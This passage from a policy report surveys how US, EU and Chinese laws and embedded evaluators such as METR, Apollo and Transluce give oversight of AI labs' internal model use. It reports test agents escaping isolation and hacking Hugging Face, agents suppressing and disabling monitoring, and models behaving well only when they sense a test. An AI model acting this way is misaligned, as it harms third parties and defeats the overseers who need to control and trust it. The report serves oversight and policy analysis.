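$$\frac{42}{91} \approx 0.46$$

So the state would probably have first learned of such a model from the launch announcement. Even a summary due before the launch would cover the model only if the company had finished assessing it.

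### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the notice could arrive before the model is finished. It may be the earliest warning any of these laws provides, although it reveals little about how staff will use the model.

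The Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Without an exemption like this, a laboratory would have to comply in full for every failed prototype. But a company can use an unreleased model to write its production code or design the next model, and call that work development.

Kwon and Casper read the exemption more narrowly. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use", so they argue that the Act applies when a provider uses a system for real internal work in the EU. A separate exemption, for systems that exist solely for scientific research, should not cover the development of commercial models.

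The Act's preamble can support either side. It would exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper's reading seems the better one for frontier models, but it depends on the company putting the system into service in the EU, and much of the internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic happens in California.

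The Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including risks from its ability to automate AI research. They must also protect against employees, or the model itself, stealing the weights or sabotaging the company's work.

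The Code also requires a signatory to describe how it has used a model, including to develop other models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could learn a good deal about internal use from this description. But the description is part of a detailed Model Report that is due only when the company places the model on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework.

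On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access or its source code, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. These powers are much stronger than California's or New York's, but withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the model is only available inside the company.

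| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above $10^{26}$ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Information on internal use | Section of the framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same | General framework; account of past use in the Model Report |
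| Recipient and timing | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | AI Office, with the Model Report due at market placement |
| What the public gets | Framework; report on each deployed model | The same | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
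| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

### China's filing rules

China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Chinese officials therefore often learn about a new model before customers do, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

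But the measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company does not have to file a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. The review also concentrates on what a chatbot might tell people, especially about politics, so it would be a poor test of whether a model could escape from a company's computers. Chinese authorities have other ways to get information from a company, including broad national security laws, and may know more about internal models than the filing rules require companies to disclose.

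### A common standard for internal-use reports

The American laws let companies decide what to put in their summaries. In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a common format that would suit California, New York and the EU. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a company report on any internal system riskier than everything it has released. A system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes hidden goals harder to rule out.

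The company would argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. If a new model or an incident undermined the argument, the company would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. For Claude Mythos Preview, 14 days from the start of internal use would have been March 10, four weeks before launch. Quarterly reports would continue in case many small changes added up to a large one.

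The standard asks for evidence about two dangers:

| | The model acts harmfully on its own | An employee misuses or steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Benchmark scores; share of the company's real coding tasks it can do; ability to reason covertly | How much more it helps with attacks than public models do; how easily users can defeat its safeguards |
| Motive | Behavior when it appears unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal workings | Security vetting; records of past violations |
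| Opportunity | Permissions; monitoring; results of attempts to defeat the monitoring | Number of staff with each level of access; logs; defenses against people who try to manipulate staff |

Some of the indicators would also show how far AI has taken over a laboratory's research. A company could compare the computing power it uses for AI-designed experiments with the computing power it uses for those designed by people. It could also compare the cost of running models for research with researchers' salaries. Governments now have to guess at these figures from company statements.

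Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's inability to do harm to weaken first, because models keep improving. They think evidence about motive will eventually matter most but is also the hardest to get, since models sometimes behave well only because they detect signs of a test. Companies would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. They would submit the part about employees to the regulator confidentially, because it could help a thief.

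This would be much more useful than a free-form summary because a regulator could compare companies. But it is still self-assessment, and no law requires companies to follow it. The standard also judges an internal model by how much risk it adds beyond that from publicly available systems. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if public models become more dangerous every year, the risk a company can accept internally rises too.

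### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to be isolated from the Internet, but they got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test, while Hugging Face thought they were trying to get the answers. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

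*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 had been in force for six months but did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called this a mistake.

The problem is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in fell far short of that. The closest fit is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke it.

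A lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that escaping from a test environment is not in itself deceptive.

New York's law has the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is uncertain whether the Act covered experimental models in an internal test.

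OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published a longer account on August 26. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. If the agents had compromised only OpenAI's own computers, people outside the company might never have learned of it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of loss-of-control risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the promise was part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it could bring a penalty under SB 53, even though the break-in itself might not.

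### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about over 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. The investigation seems to have uncovered far more than OpenAI had published, but it began only after a publicly visible incident.

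Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory has encountered the same problem and that the suit appears to single out one company. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and its published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

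The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights the whole community shares. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is small compared with SB 53's maximum. But a judge in this case could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its safety rules.

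Boone adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This looks more like a reportable incident under SB 53 than the break-in does. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

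### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, with the power to block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws.

| Proposal | Main backer or status | What it would add before release |
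|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A requirement to get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would give officials the clearest veto, because a company would need their permission to release a model even if they had not yet found anything wrong. But approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A company could also keep using a model to develop its successor while waiting for a decision.

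The SAFE AI Act would give the government the best access, since its evaluators could see a model while staff were still working on it. The act would also avoid a problem that Kwon and Casper found in an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. That bill would have let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but only if they already knew which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying applied only once the model left the developer's custody.

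The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. This liability would give companies a reason to be careful during testing, even when no evaluator is watching.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

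## Outside evaluators and employees inside the laboratories

Outsiders can usually examine an unreleased American model only if the company invites them. That would change if Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies used to invite outsiders mostly to test models that were almost ready for release. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it had given early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model to the American and British safety institutes, METR and two other private groups.

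Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn that from the model alone. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it became an embedded evaluator seven weeks later, but OpenAI's agents did break out during an internal test.

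### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering). The companies also described how their staff used and monitored these models and how fast capabilities were improving.

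METR assessed each company at a point in time, whether or not the company was about to release anything. This approach suits internal deployment better than a review tied to a launch. Anthropic's staff first got access to Claude Mythos Preview that month, six weeks before the public announcement.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment window closed. The companies could not veto it, but they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response.

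Earlier contracts had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval, and such terms continued after the pilot. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. A company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, even after reading its private report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part for a while. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgment.

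METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Dropping a claim you can't fully defend is ordinary editorial care, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would worry less about losing access.

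METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started.

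The team's six members have company computers and desks, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

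Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories the two sides defined beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether material falls into a category.

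The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore matter more, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

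Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had been written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. When METR later got stronger rights, it also got access to far more information that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

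METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still told readers something they could not have learned from Anthropic. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

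METR's review came out 113 days after July 15, about one doubling time on its measure of the tasks that models can complete.

Anthropic has other evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish. One is the consulting firm Accenture, which, unlike METR, has a commercial interest in the industry because it helps businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

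### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with four organizations, each of which has a defined task. They include Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for the others.

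| Assessor | What it studies | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
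| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication or to redact confidential information. Under Apollo's agreement, redactions may include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't demand one simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo and Transluce may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a list of the further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

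Transluce's staff can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about such models. The public will therefore hear only about models that outsiders can already test. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but the foundation controls the company, so this is still internal oversight.

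The rules on talking to OpenAI's employees are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far. It can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's half-informed remark published as a finding. It also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true, although Apollo may then report the refusal.

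Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to interview staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

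Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors because OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own pilot did not provide that level of access. The program does cover training runs and internal use, which tests of a launch candidate would miss.

### The comparison with bank examiners

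Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic likened METR's team to the resident examiners who work inside large banks.

The Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the US Treasury, appoints the examiners of national banks. The banks pay for them through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss them. Federal law entitles an examiner to look into "all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. If the bank refuses to fix a serious problem, the examiner's agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing, and it kept the limit until 2025.

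Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, an agreement determines what METR may see, and METR cannot order the company to do anything. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who enter its offices, though it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

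Gyges is right about authority. The evidence on independence is more mixed, because METR takes no money from the companies and openly disagreed with Anthropic within three weeks of the October announcement. Strict rules about friendships might disqualify many of the few people who can do this work. Rules about jobs seem more practical. American law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

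METR is more transparent than a bank examiner, whose findings are normally secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own mistakes. The supervisors had access to the bank and authority over it, but did not use that authority in time. METR can warn the public about a problem, within the limits of the redactions, but must rely on Anthropic to fix it.

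### What employees may report, and to whom

An embedded evaluator works on a few questions for a few weeks or months, while employees see what happens every day. For years, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth a great deal of money. OpenAI dropped the clause after the press reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct.

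California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may also report violations of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their directors every quarter.

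The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists or private evaluators. An engineer in another department who happens to discover a danger has to rely on older laws, which mostly cover only reports of suspected rule violations. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify as a catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported it could have trouble using the new protection.

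A 2016 US law protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking. It does not extend that protection to people who disclose one to the outside evaluator METR. European law offers broader protection, at least for staff in Europe. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and sometimes protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act.

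### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

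The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have reasonable rules about which files employees may share outside it, and a researcher can break one while trying to inform an evaluator accurately. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what their instructions were, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar conduct by others.

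SB 53 may not have helped them even if their account is right, since a private nonprofit is not among the recipients it lists. Other employment laws might apply, but an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question can't wait for a court to decide whether they do.

OpenAI announced its embedded assessors 38 days after the dismissals. A written list of approved contacts could make conversations safer for the people on it, who would know they have permission. The dismissals and the approval rule together give everyone else a strong reason to stay quiet. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

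### Access by invitation

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. METR's team was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed the idea, much sooner than a new law could have put government evaluators there. Such arrangements can also give evaluators more access. The California and New York laws entitle officials to summaries of a company's risk assessments, while METR has read raw chains of thought and used internal tools. Staff may speak more openly to someone who cannot fine their employer, and companies may hand over material that no official would have known to request.

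Giving outside evaluators access can also lead laboratories to fix problems. METR's October study *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

In return, the company chooses the evaluator and much of what the evaluator examines. If it is worried about one training run, it can offer a different one, or it can decline to invite anyone if all of them worry it. Financial incentives strengthen the temptation to avoid scrutiny. In October Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家, and was describing its safety measures at length to investors. That gives it a reason to admit respected evaluators, but also to hope that they find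 nothing alarming.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish evidence so researchers can debate it and develop standards. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment illustrate the problem, because readers got the evaluator's judgment without most of the evidence behind it. Some of that evidence could help rivals or thieves, so publishing everything is not always realistic, but a regulator could receive the unredacted report, as OpenAI's board committee will.

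Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Because the questions and terms differ from company to company, readers will not be able to tell which laboratory is safer, even from excellent reports.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law could also stop a company from expelling an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, and protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions. These protections would make it easier for METR to report that a model should be delayed, though they would not give METR the power to delay it.
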